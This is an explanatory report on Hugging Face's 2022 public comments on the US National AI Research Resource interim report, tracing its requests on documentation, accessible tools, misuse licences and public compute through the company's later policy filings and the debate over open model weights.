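# Hugging Face's comments on the US National AI Research Resource

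## The National AI Research Resource and the 2022 call for comments

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan for shared American research infrastructure. It would give researchers and students computing power, data, training materials and support without requiring them to belong to a large company or a rich university. It had not yet been built in May 2022, when a federal advisory committee, the NAIRR Task Force, published an interim report. The government invited the public to comment on the report. Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public platform for AI models and datasets, replied with a two-page memo and later posted a summary on its blog. Several of the memo's requests respond to numbered recommendations in the interim report and are hard to understand without some knowledge of those recommendations.

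### The resource divide

Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of data through specialised computers, which adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training had become steeply more expensive by 2022. The NAIRR Task Force wrote that only the very largest private firms could still take part in some subfields. In less demanding subfields, the expense had concentrated the work in big companies and the best-funded universities.

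The Task Force was concerned that talent was leaving most universities for a few corporations and that the people designing AI systems remained a narrow group. Among US residents who received AI doctorates in 2020, about 2 percent were Black and 7 percent Hispanic, while roughly half were non-Hispanic White and three in ten Asian. By one estimate, women earned about a fifth of that year's AI doctorates in North America. The Task Force linked this lack of diversity to biased tools and a poorer range of ideas. The figures cover only who earns a doctorate, and a shortage of computing power can be at most one reason for the disparities.

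Some of the evidence for the divide came from people who were already campaigning for a remedy. For its claim about the very largest firms, the Task Force cited a 2021 Stanford report by Daniel Ho and colleagues on how to build a national AI research resource. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) had spent 2020 leading 22 computer science universities and a bipartisan group of lawmakers in a push for a "National Research Cloud", according to HAI's *National Research Cloud*. HAI's co-director, Fei-Fei Li, sat on the Task Force. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, and a contributor to the blog of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, likewise described many types of AI research as too expensive for most academic groups.

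Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. The Act defined the NAIRR as a system to give researchers and students across the sciences access to computing resources housed with public, AI-ready datasets, along with educational tools and user support. It directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, to set up a task force in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

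Congress asked the Task Force to assess whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to write a roadmap covering nine matters, including governance, security, civil liberties and long-term funding. The Task Force could not build or run anything, and it had to wind up within 90 days of submitting its final report. OSTP and NSF launched it on 10 June 2021 with 12 members, split equally between academia, government and private organisations. Its chairs were Lynne Parker of OSTP and, from October 2021, Manish Parashar of NSF. Members included Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, and Dan Stanzione, who directed a supercomputing centre in Texas. By the time of the interim report, the Task Force had held seven public meetings and heard from 39 outside experts.

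### What the interim report proposed

The Task Force set four goals for the NAIRR: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve the country's research capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It wanted these goals met in a way that protected privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

Its central design choice was to federate resources rather than have the government build one giant computing centre. University supercomputers, machines at national laboratories, commercial cloud services and existing data collections would keep their separate owners, follow common technical standards and be available through a single web portal. The Task Force planned for tens of thousands of users, and a database search had found more than 20,000 active AI researchers in the United States. It also warned that many existing research machines were already running at or near capacity, so the NAIRR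 would also need substantial new hardware, bought in stages so that it did not all age at once.

Physical distance between data and processors also limits such a system. A training dataset could plausibly be a terabyte, the size of one public collection of recorded speech. The Task Force calculated that moving a terabyte over a regional optical network at one gigabit per second takes several hours. The same data reaches the processors in seconds from the file system of a high-performance computing cluster. This difference explains the aim, already in the Act, of keeping data and computing power together.

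The Task Force recommended that a single management entity outside government, with its own expert staff, run the NAIRR's daily operations. It had considered giving the job to a federal agency, which would have made responsibility clear, but feared that a single agency would steer the NAIRR towards its own mission and that slow procurement rules would hamper it. It did not specify the type of entity, which could be a university, a non-profit, a consortium or a federally funded research centre. A board of governors would set policy and hold the executives to account. Outside advisory bodies would evaluate the system and advise on subjects from data quality to ethics. The first request in Hugging Face's memo concerns who should sit on these bodies.

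The main users would be US-based researchers and students at academic institutions, non-profits and federal agencies, along with start-ups and small businesses holding certain federal research grants. Other companies would get limited access, only for research in the public interest, and would have to publish their results. Anyone wanting computing time would submit a research proposal. Only some resources would be free. The Task Force also recommended yearly training in privacy and civil rights for all users, and an ethics review of the system's resources and the research done with them.

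Private firms could also take part as suppliers of computing power, data or other services through the portal. Under such rules, a well-funded company like Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, probably had more to gain as a supplier, or as an example for the NAIRR to follow, than as a user. Hugging Face did not discuss its own prospects in this way.

### The call for comments

A request for information is a US agency's public call for written comments. Answering is voluntary, and the agency need not follow the advice it receives. OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 25 May, the day the interim report came out. Comments were due by 11:59 p.m. on 30 June. People could also contribute at a two-hour public listening session on 23 June.

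The rules were simple. Each person or institution could send one response of at most ten pages, keyed to a list of lettered topics:

- a. the vision for the NAIRR
- b. how to establish, govern and sustain it
- c. its resources, including data, computing power and training
- d. security and access controls
- e. privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- f. how to build it in phases
- g. anything else relevant

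OSTP and NSF asked respondents who disagreed with the Task Force to offer alternatives. They also asked for descriptions of best practices or existing models that the Task Force might consider. In its memo, Hugging Face repeatedly cited its own products and projects as examples, which was partly advertising but also responded to this request.

The number of responses to the 2022 call is slightly uncertain. The published collection, OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), gives 23 responses on its cover page but lists 24 in its contents, without explanation. The record of an earlier call, OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), has a similar mismatch, with 84 responses on the cover and 79 entries in the contents, though an appendix to the interim report lists all 84 names. Clerical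 error seems the most likely cause in both cases, and the discrepancies don't affect anything of substance.

Hugging Face is on neither list of respondents for 2021. Its response in 2022 is more noticeable because far fewer organisations wrote that year. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, NASA and the national laboratories all responded in 2021 but not in 2022. Eleven organisations responded both times, among them IBM, the AI developer Anthropic, Stanford HAI, Consumer Reports and the US Chamber of Commerce. The newcomers included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and ACT | The App Association, which represents small software firms. The first call was open for ten weeks, after an extension, and the second for five, which may explain part of the drop.

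### Hugging Face in 2022

The company was founded in 2016. It began with language-processing technology, then moved to an open-source software library and a platform where others could find well-known language models, according to VentureBeat's *Fresh off 2B valuation machine learning platform Hugging Face*. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted the nickname "GitHub of machine learning", after the site where programmers store and share code. On 9 May 2022, seven weeks before the memo, the company announced that it had raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022). Perez (2022) noted in *Hugging Face Pulls in $100M Series C to Hire, Develop Product* that it had raised $40 million a year earlier.

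The Hugging Face Hub is a platform that holds models, datasets and "Spaces", small web applications that let visitors try a model. In October 2021 Julien Simon of Hugging Face wrote of more than 16,000 models and 1,600 datasets, and by May 2022 SiliconANGLE put the number of models above 100,000. The public could use these freely. The company made its money from extras such as direct access to computing resources and customer support, according to Data Center Frontier's *Hugging Face Gets Hyperscalers and AI Vendors to Work (and Invest) Together*. That article describes a somewhat later period, when the Hub had passed 300,000 models, but Simon was already offering businesses help with their projects in 2021.

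Most of what the Hub offers depends on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and outsiders can only send the model queries. Open models help university groups with small budgets because adapting a downloaded model to their own data is far less expensive than training one from scratch. This eases the shortage that worried the Task Force but does not remove it, because a group still needs computers to adapt a model and cannot study how training choices shape a large model if it can never afford to train one.

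A downloaded file of parameters contains very little information about the model, so developers attach documentation. A model card is a short, structured document that states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. The card for a model that flags abusive comments on a news site might give the developer and version, state that the model should assist human moderators and should not delete posts on its own, identify the comments used for testing, and report error rates separately for different dialects of English. It might also warn that the model often mistakes quoted insults for real ones. A datasheet similarly records why and how someone collected a dataset and which uses suit it. In May 2022 Hugging Face added a feature to the Hub that lets any user propose changes, including to these documents, and one suggested use was to improve what model cards disclose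 about bias.

In the memo, Hugging Face called itself "an open-source and open-science platform" but defined neither term. The closest thing to a definition from that period is in an ethical charter of 19 May 2022 by Hugging Face's multimodal research group, which was starting a project on models that handle more than one kind of data. The group wrote that openness concerns both processes and results. Researchers should describe their data, tools and experimental conditions precisely, and should make the finished tools and trained models accessible to everyone without discrimination, "for use within the intended scope". The group conceded that sharing can conflict with fairness or privacy, so each case needs its own judgement. By contrast, the usual definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to restrict what people use the program for. The charter governed one project and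 was not company policy, but the memo also combines wide access with limits on use.

Hugging Face was new to this kind of lobbying. The NAIRR response is the earliest entry in its own index of policy filings, which now runs to 2026. The memo is dated 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, and signed by Irene Solaiman, who was the company's head of global policy by late 2023. Hugging Face used two of the ten pages allowed to ask for expert advisers, documentation standards, easier tools, monitoring for misuse and resources in several languages. Its public summary, *AI Policy @🤗* (2022), dates the submission to "late June 2022", and Solaiman's author page on Hugging Face dates the summary to 1 August 2022.

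## What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face organized the memo by the chapters of the interim report and tied most of its requests to numbered recommendations or findings. It commented on four of the seven lettered topics: the vision for the NAIRR, its resources, its security, and privacy and civil rights. It wrote that it had no "specific, actionable feedback" on the chapters it did not mention, so an omission signals neither support nor opposition.

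### Expert advisers

The first request concerns the external advisory bodies in Recommendation 2-3. The NAIRR Task Force listed eight subjects on which these bodies might advise, with technological advances and ethics as separate items. Hugging Face wanted the NAIRR to favour technical experts "with a track record of ethical innovation", who could cover both subjects, within a diverse and interdisciplinary group. It argued that these experts could judge what was feasible for the most advanced systems and how to avoid worsening bias or enabling malicious use.

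Beyond that preference, the request adds little to what the Task Force had already planned. Hugging Face did not say how the NAIRR should choose its advisers or whether managers would have to follow their advice. It also proposed no rule for advisers whose employers might want to sell services to the NAIRR, although the one person it named, Margaret Mitchell, was its own chief ethics scientist.

### Documentation templates

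The Task Force had found that research data were generally poorly documented and that standards for labelling them were often patchy or missing. It wanted NAIRR staff to help each research field develop its own standards. Hugging Face preferred that the NAIRR itself supply standards and templates, based on model cards for models and datasheets for datasets. The documents should give developers enough detail, report the ethical issues their authors had examined, and still be readable for people without technical training.

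Hugging Face wrote that a template would also "function as a checklist". It can do so because its questions are set before the author starts writing. Without a template, the developer of a comment-moderation model could omit its error rates for different dialects, and few readers would notice. If the template has a heading for them, the developer must run the test, admit that they haven't, or leave a visible gap.

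Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) described a similar effect in *Social Context of LLMs*, an article published the day before the memo's date. They had worked on the release of BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the BigScience workshop, a research collaboration that Hugging Face hosted with the French government. Writing BLOOM's model card made its authors work through possible misuses, which influenced the tests they chose and the uses they prohibited. This account comes from people committed to the method, including Mitchell, and BigScience had more than 1,000 participants to draw on. A graduate student documenting a model alone might give the same headings much less thought.

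No template can ensure that the answers are true or useful. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, though only 376 had fields specifically about safety. Developers often warned in general terms that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining how they had tested it or when its safeguards failed. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how fully its card covered safety. The researchers measured coverage by counting keywords, which shows whether a card mentions a subject but not how well it addresses it.

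Hugging Face's standard template leaves the sections on bias, risks and limitations optional. The NAIRR could have refused any model or dataset without a completed form. That would have prevented blank sections, but someone would still have had to read the answers and check a sample against the model's actual behaviour. Developers have an interest in describing their own work favourably. To counter this, Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms, but Hugging Face asked for neither in its memo.

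### Tools for people who do not program

For its third request, Hugging Face combined four of the Task Force's recommendations:

- user-friendly access through the portal (4-20)
- technical support and training materials for different skill levels (4-23)
- a searchable catalogue of training materials (4-24)
- a help desk and expert consultants (4-26)

Hugging Face also wanted the NAIRR to serve experts whose knowledge matters to AI but who lack the technical skill to use its computers. It asked for educational resources, simple interfaces and "low- or no-code tools", which let users carry out complex tasks, such as training a model, with little or no programming. For example, a housing researcher with several thousand tenant complaints, already sorted by type, could upload the file, select a task from a menu and receive a model that sorts new complaints. Hugging Face cited its own AutoTrain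 as one such tool for language models. It also pointed to two of its Spaces, an image generator and an assistant that answered questions using Wikipedia.

The Task Force had already partly addressed this in Recommendation 4-13, which Hugging Face did not cite. Under that plan, novices could use ready-made services, such as software that reads text from images. Letting them train their own models, as Hugging Face wanted, would go well beyond that. Hugging Face also did not mention Recommendation 4-25, in which the Task Force said that the NAIRR should not develop new teaching content. Hugging Face's request conflicts with that recommendation only if it expected the NAIRR to write courses rather than collect existing ones.

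Simple tools automate decisions that a programmer would otherwise make, and the user may not know enough to question them. Hugging Face did not discuss this risk. If near-identical complaints appear in both the training data and the test data, the housing researcher's model will look more accurate than it is. A good consultant would spot the problem, but the Task Force expected experts in particular disciplines to be hard to find.

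### Guarding against misuse

Chapter 5 of the interim report is mostly about cybersecurity. The Task Force wanted to keep intruders out and prevent leaks of confidential data, and it proposed stricter access rules for more sensitive data. Hugging Face raised a different danger, that people might use the NAIRR's models and datasets to cause harm. It asked the NAIRR to monitor closely, or "gate", models and datasets that someone had created with harmful intent or that contained a disproportionate amount of harmful content. Gating means users must meet conditions before they get access. The NAIRR and its advisers would define harm and keep the definition up to date. The definition would cover at least serious bias, political disinformation and hate speech.

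Any such rule has to allow research on harmful material. Researchers need collections of hate speech, for example, to build systems that detect it. The Task Force itself wanted the NAIRR to encourage deliberately biased datasets for the study of bias. Gating could allow this work by admitting only researchers with an approved project, but Hugging Face did not say who would decide individual cases.

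Hugging Face also asked the NAIRR to invest in legal expertise to write Responsible AI Licenses, so that the NAIRR could act against anyone who misused its resources. As an example, Hugging Face linked to a post about BLOOM's licence, which was then six weeks old.

### How a Responsible AI License works

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, can give the same broad permission to copy and adapt a model as an open-source licence while forbidding certain uses. According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, such a licence must also require anyone who redistributes the work to impose at least the same restrictions. The idea predates BLOOM, as *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), by Danish Contractor and colleagues, had already described licences as a legally enforceable way for developers to decide how others may reuse their systems, as a complement to legislation.

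BigScience (2022) gave users of BLOOM a free licence to copy, modify and distribute the model, but forbade 13 uses. These include spreading verifiably false information to harm others, giving medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Some of the restrictions came from the model card, where BLOOM's developers had recorded the model's limitations.

Suppose a software company adapts BLOOM to summarise documents and sells the product to a police department. The company must write the restrictions into its contract with the department. If officers then use the product to predict which suspects will commit fraud, the department breaks the terms, even though it has never dealt with BigScience.

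To enforce those terms, a licensor needs a legal basis. Open licences generally rest on copyright, but Chae and colleagues note that a model's parameters may not qualify because copyright requires a human author. The courts have not settled the question. A licensor could use contract law instead, but would have to show that the user agreed to the terms. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to and that users may never have noticed.

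The licensor also has to discover the violation. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but this is of little help when a downloaded copy runs on a private machine. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, called the tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". Existing scanners can help find licensed code inside another program, but they are less able to show what the code is being used for.

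Restrictions on a model can be hard to trace after several parties have reused it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes how datasets and models with no declared rights acquire definite licences further down the chain of reuse, and reports that no existing tool can audit a whole chain automatically.

Even a licensor who finds a violation may choose to do nothing. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative's guide to a later and nearly identical licence, the drafters said they left enforcement to each licensor's discretion. They argued that the restrictions deter misuse even without active enforcement, but conceded that this might not be enough for openly released models. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such clauses had not been tested in court.

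Inside the NAIRR, the managers could presumably withdraw a user's access, which would be simpler than enforcing a licence. They would know who was using the system because the Task Force wanted users to sign agreements and submit their projects for review. A licence would matter more once a model had left the NAIRR. But under the Task Force's plans, users would keep the intellectual property in whatever they developed. The NAIRR could attach a RAIL to its own models, but it would need a further rule to make students attach one to models they had trained. Hugging Face asked for help with drafting licences but did not address who would own the models or who would look for violations.

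RAILs were also rare at the time. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted 209 models with such licences on Hugging Face in September 2022, about 1 percent of the licensed models there. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24 percent. In the 2025 study the share was 12.1 percent of nearly 650,000 licensed models, or about 79,000. The two studies may classify licences somewhat differently, but the number seems to have kept rising while the share fell. Contractor, an early proponent of these licences, worked on both studies. Their figures show that many developers were willing to adopt a RAIL, but they don't measure whether the licences prevent harm.

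### Resources in several languages

Hugging Face asked the NAIRR to provide resources in several languages "at minimum", perhaps starting with the most widely spoken languages in the United States. This went beyond Finding 6-1, in which the Task Force said that protecting privacy and civil rights required involving a wide range of people. The Task Force wanted plain-language explanations of datasets and AI applications, suited to different reading levels and abilities, but did not mention translation.

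"Resources" could mean instructions and training materials, or datasets. Hugging Face probably meant both, since it went on to praise groups that build datasets and tests in their own languages. The case for datasets is stronger, because most researchers at American universities can presumably read an English manual, and translating it would not show whether a model treats Spanish or Vietnamese speakers fairly. Jernite and colleagues had found earlier methods for measuring bias of limited use for BLOOM, partly because those methods focused on English. Hugging Face did not estimate the cost of either kind of resource or say which should come first.

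### Computing power and ethics review

Hugging Face said nothing in the memo about how much computing power the NAIRR should have, what kind it should buy or how it should divide it among researchers. The Task Force had made detailed proposals on all of this, such as a quick review for small initial requests and no second application for researchers who already held federal grants. Hugging Face skipped the entire chapter on governance, funding and allocation, even though the memo was well under the page limit. The memo is therefore poor evidence of Hugging Face's views in 2022 on computing power that government pays for or provides for research.

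Hugging Face's silence on Recommendation 6-2, which calls for an ethics review of all resources and research, is more surprising because that recommendation is in the same chapter as the finding on diverse stakeholders. Outside reviewers would help vet datasets before the NAIRR admitted them, with stricter criteria for those more likely to raise privacy or civil rights concerns. People whom a high-risk dataset might affect would have a say even after its owners had added privacy protections. For federally funded research, the NAIRR could rely on existing institutional review boards, which examine studies involving people. Reviewers would also periodically check the results to see whether the research had led to violations of anyone's rights.

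The closest the memo comes to requesting a review board is its requests for expert advisers and for documentation that reports ethical considerations. Unlike a review board, which can refuse permission, advisers can only warn against a project, and a model card can only describe its risks. Hugging Face also proposed gating harmful models and datasets, which would have required someone with the authority to refuse access. The reviewers in Recommendation 6-2 were obvious candidates, but Hugging Face did not suggest them.

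### The public summary

The blog post, Hugging Face's *Comments on U.S. National AI Research Resource Interim Report*, summarizes all five requests. It omits the Task Force's recommendation numbers, so a reader cannot easily tell which parts of the request respond to existing plans. It still calls for dataset documentation but no longer mentions datasheets, so model cards are the only format it names.

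The post also omits the sentence about monitoring or gating harmful models and datasets. The heading still refers to monitoring, and the passages on defining harm and writing licences remain. However, gating was the only measure in the memo that would have kept some people from obtaining a model or dataset. Omitting it makes Hugging Face appear to favour open access with action against misuse afterwards. The company was probably just shortening its text, and it told readers that the memo went into more detail. The memo is still the better source for its position on open models.

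### The charge of self-promotion

A sceptical official could have read the memo as an advertisement. Hugging Face described Mitchell, its own employee, as "a natural example of an external advisor" and recommended its own AutoTrain and Spaces as examples of accessible tools. The licence and the multilingual project it cited both came from BigScience, which Hugging Face hosted. The Task Force had suggested that the NAIRR might pay a commercial company to build and maintain its portal, and Hugging Face could plausibly have bid for that work.

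Hugging Face could fairly reply that the government had asked for examples and that the company knew its own best. It presented its comments as "informed by our experiences" and did not ask the NAIRR to buy anything. Other companies did much the same. IBM called itself a leader in hybrid cloud technology, which combines private and commercial computing services, and recommended that the NAIRR use a hybrid cloud.

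This reply works better for some examples than for others. Mitchell and her co-authors developed model cards while she was at Google, so Hugging Face was not promoting its own invention by recommending them, although a federal standard based on them would have suited its platform. AutoTrain showed that no-code training was possible, but Hugging Face gave no figures on who used it or how good the resulting models were. The reply is weakest for Mitchell's nomination. She was well qualified, but Hugging Face could have described the expertise it wanted without naming its own employee, or named independent candidates as well.

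## Hugging Face's later filings and its case for public compute

The memo was the first of many filings. By May 2026, Hugging Face's public index listed 18 to US executive agencies, the latest a March 2026 response to the Department of Energy. They cover topics including copyright and the government's own use of AI, but two concerns from the memo recur: how developers should document models and datasets, and how people outside the largest companies can take part in AI research. On the second, Hugging Face eventually made the argument about computing power that it had left out in 2022.

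### From optional templates to a condition of funding

Hugging Face took its request for templates to a second agency in September 2022, when it commented on a draft of the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Hugging Face asked for "optional templates for documentation" and for advice on how much developers should disclose at each stage of a system's life. The Task Force had not yet issued its final report, which came out in January 2023.

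The memo had not called its templates optional. The softer wording probably reflects the audience, since the NAIRR could set conditions for people using its machines, while NIST was writing for every company in the country. Hugging Face also acknowledged that documentation can raise intellectual property and privacy concerns. BigScience had published a catalogue of its training data and the results of its tests on BLOOM, but a commercial firm might not want to publish as much.

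The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, found that voluntary disclosure was producing very uneven results. Its *AI System Disclosures* (2024), which cites a June 2023 comment from Hugging Face among many others, compared what several developers had published. Meta had broken down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, but described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from public sources. OpenAI had declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. BLOOMZ, a later version of BLOOM, came with a concise model card and a detailed account of its data. NTIA complained that readers could not easily compare such documents, or tell whether a developer was hiding something or did not know it. An optional template would not solve this, because a developer with something to hide can decline to use it.

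Hugging Face's own requests became firmer. In March 2024 it told NTIA that it required documentation for any model or dataset with more than 10,000 downloads on its platform (Hugging Face, 2024). In comments to NIST that June, it wanted developers to be required to specify a model's intended scope and capabilities, and to report any departure from them as a flaw (Hugging Face, 2024). By March 2026 it was asking the Department of Energy to make standardised model cards, dataset cards and test reports a condition of its grants (Hugging Face, 2026).

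A figure in the 2026 filing helps explain the change. Among more than 850,000 models that Hugging Face analyzed, the share disclosing their training data fell from nearly 80 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. This is only one kind of disclosure, and the mix of people uploading models may have changed. Still, the decline suggests that encouragement alone was not working.

### NIST's 2026 templates

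In March 2025 NIST began a project called Zero Drafts, in which it writes a preliminary standard and hands it to private standards bodies to finish. NIST made documentation one of the first two topics. Hugging Face commented on the project that April, and in September Hugging Face (2025) sent further comments on the other topic, the testing of AI systems. NIST published an outline of the documentation standard the same month, in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). A full draft followed in July 2026, by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. It has one template for datasets and one for models:

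| Heading | Dataset template | Model template |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Not included |
| Design | Not included | Optional |
| Training | Not included | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
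| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The headings cover most of what a model card or datasheet contains, so the draft's format is close to what Hugging Face requested in the memo. But the developer of the comment-moderation model described earlier could give its name and version, omit the error rates for different dialects, and still conform to the basic template. NIST also offers a more detailed default profile with more requirements, which organisations can modify or replace. The strictest rule is that developers who publish test results must put them under the evaluation heading, so readers will know where to look for any test results.

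Hugging Face had also wanted developers to report the ethical issues they had examined. Neither template has a heading for ethics, though an analysis of risks can go under evaluation. Like the memo, the draft by Amironesei and Dunietz recommends plain language for public readers and describes the checklist effect, in which writing up how tests cover a model's intended uses can reveal cases the developer forgot to test. It gives more weight than the memo did to the drawbacks of disclosure, which can expose trade secrets or help attackers.

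NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026. It plans to submit the finished version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, where it expects to be "just one voice among many". Any resulting standard will be voluntary, but a funder could require its grantees to follow it. Hugging Face had asked the Department of Energy to set roughly this kind of requirement for documentation four months before the draft appeared.

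### The argument for public compute

Public compute is computing power that government pays for or provides for research. Hugging Face's case for it starts from the point that a free model is of little use to someone without a machine to run it on. In its March 2024 filing to NTIA, the company distinguished available models from accessible ones. It wrote that research institutions, especially those working in the public interest, should have "infrastructural support" as well as access, and cited the NAIRR pilot, a trial version that NSF had launched earlier that year, as a source of that support.

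Outsiders with a suitable machine can test models as well as build them. Some tests require access to a model's parameters. For instance, researchers must run a model on hardware they control to measure how much energy it uses. Designing a new test also takes many trial runs, which are cheaper on a local copy. Hugging Face had used open models to develop a test for bias in image generators before applying it to commercial ones. It argued that outside testers were needed because a company selling a model may unintentionally understate the model's faults.

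Once a model is released, copying it costs almost nothing, so a single grant of computing time can in principle support thousands of later projects. This is the basis for Hugging Face's claim that reuse multiplies the public return.

Access to public machines does not by itself produce open models. A start-up could train a model on them and keep it closed, and under the Task Force's plans users would own what they developed. Hugging Face proposed two remedies. In its March 2025 filing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it asked the government to reserve part of its computing infrastructure for open-source projects (Hugging Face, 2025). A year later it asked the Department of Energy to make open release the default for everything the department funds, with delayed or conditional release where security or intellectual property required it. The second proposal goes much further because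 it would change the terms for every grantee instead of setting aside a share for those who already wanted to publish.

In May 2025, Hugging Face commented on the government's research strategy and argued for public funding even though private firms were already spending heavily on AI. Its summary of those comments, *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, argues that private investors neglect fields such as public health and climate adaptation, which can produce great public value but little profit. The company compared AI with GPS and the internet, which government had backed early, and called for the NAIRR to become a permanent, publicly funded "compute backbone". Some of its capacity would go to high-risk and interdisciplinary research.

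The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but its numbers are poor. In 2024 Hugging Face wrote that investment in open technology "pays off over 1000x". In 2025 it raised the figure to 2,000, saying that $4 billion of investment could generate $8 trillion. Both figures appear to come from the same study of open-source software, which compared the cost of writing widely used programs once (about $4 billion) with what users would spend if each had to replace them ($8.8 trillion). The ratio leaves out the cost of programs that nobody used, so it is not a return on investment. It also doesn't show what additional public money would achieve, or whether the same would hold for AI models, which go out of date quickly. Hugging Face was more careful in 2024, when it presented the software figures as context for what open models might do.

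### BLOOM as a test of the argument

BLOOM supports the first step of the argument, at least for a large collaboration backed by a well-funded company. BigScience trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris, using 384 specialised processors for about three and a half months. Two French public research bodies provided the computing time, which BigScience valued at about €3 million. A university group with eight such processors would have needed about 14 years for the same work.

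BigScience published BLOOM under its Responsible AI License, and researchers adapted it into BLOOMZ without training a new model from scratch. They also published their data and methods, so NTIA could use BLOOMZ as its example of good documentation.

The multiplied return is harder to establish, because BLOOM was not the only large open model of 2022. Hugging Face told NTIA that both BLOOM and Meta's OPT had followed OpenAI's closed GPT-3, and Meta had released OPT without using a public supercomputer. Crediting public compute with everything people did with BLOOM assumes that they could not have used OPT instead, but for many English-language projects they probably could have. BLOOM's more distinctive contributions were its range of languages and the openness of its development, from the choice of data onwards. A company with a product to sell would have had less reason to pay for those.

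Hugging Face's 2024 filing used BLOOM as an example of open development but didn't mention the French computing grant. Mentioning it would have strengthened the case for public compute, because the grant is better evidence than the thousandfold return.

Falling costs complicate the case further. In March 2025 Hugging Face wrote that models with 2 billion parameters could do work that had required more than 100 billion two years earlier. If so, researchers can do far more with a given amount of public compute than they could in 2022, but universities also need less help to build a useful model. The need remains greatest for research on the largest models, and €3 million would cover little of that work.

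### From preventing harm to winning a competition

In 2022, Hugging Face justified its requests mainly by the need to prevent harm and include more people. In the March 2025 filing, it wrote that the United States "must lead in open-source AI and open science" and discussed economic growth at length. It did not mention hate speech or Responsible AI Licenses. A year later, it told the Department of Energy that open science could strengthen "U.S. dominance" and keep the country ahead of China.

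This is partly because the government was asking different questions. The 2022 call had a topic devoted to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. In its 2025 call on research strategy, the government asked how to secure the country's position as "the unrivaled world leader in AI", according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The Federal Register notice (2025) also presented AI as a driver of economic growth. Hugging Face says on its index page that the filings reflect what it found urgent to stress at the time of each request.

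The economic argument also predates the change of administration. The March 2024 filing includes the thousandfold return and a long passage on market concentration, along with a warning that non-consensual intimate imagery was the most serious new risk from AI models. Hugging Face also kept raising inclusion. In May 2025 it wrote about rural clinics and unequal access to computing power. In 2026 it asked for shared computing power for community colleges and for paid research places, on the grounds that unpaid ones exclude poorer students.

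In its later filings, Hugging Face added competitiveness to its earlier reasons and kept inclusion, but gave much less attention to preventing misuse. Its practical requests changed less than its reasons did. Public compute, open release and documentation can all serve either set of aims, so the company could easily present them to two very different administrations.

### The security case against open models

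Preventing misuse matters here because public compute for open models would put public money into models that anyone can download, including people who intend harm. In February 2024, NTIA asked for comments on this danger in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). "Weights" is another word for parameters, and a "dual use" model has both beneficial and dangerous applications.

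The case against release is mostly about losing control. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block users and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can do none of this. Users can also retrain a downloaded model on harmful material and so undo much of its safety training. Comparisons with open-source software are only partly reassuring, because programmers can read source code and repair a flaw, but nobody can read billions of parameters in the same way. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that open models have some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways.

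Hugging Face did not deny that open models can do harm, but argued that the government should compare them with what an attacker could use instead. Hostile states can build their own models, and a propagandist may find human writers cheaper. Closed models also reach enormous numbers of people, and users regularly get around their safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) made the same general point, urging policymakers to consider marginal risk, the danger that open release adds to what already exists.

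Hugging Face set out three conditions that must all hold for an open model to be riskier than a closed one. The attacker must need to retrain the model in a way that the closed service does not allow, software must be able to recognise the harmful output easily, and the service's safeguards must withstand simple tricks. Without the last two conditions, the closed service would give little protection for an open release to remove. For example, code that encrypts a victim's files can look much like code for a legitimate backup program. If a filter cannot tell them apart, releasing the model's parameters adds little risk.

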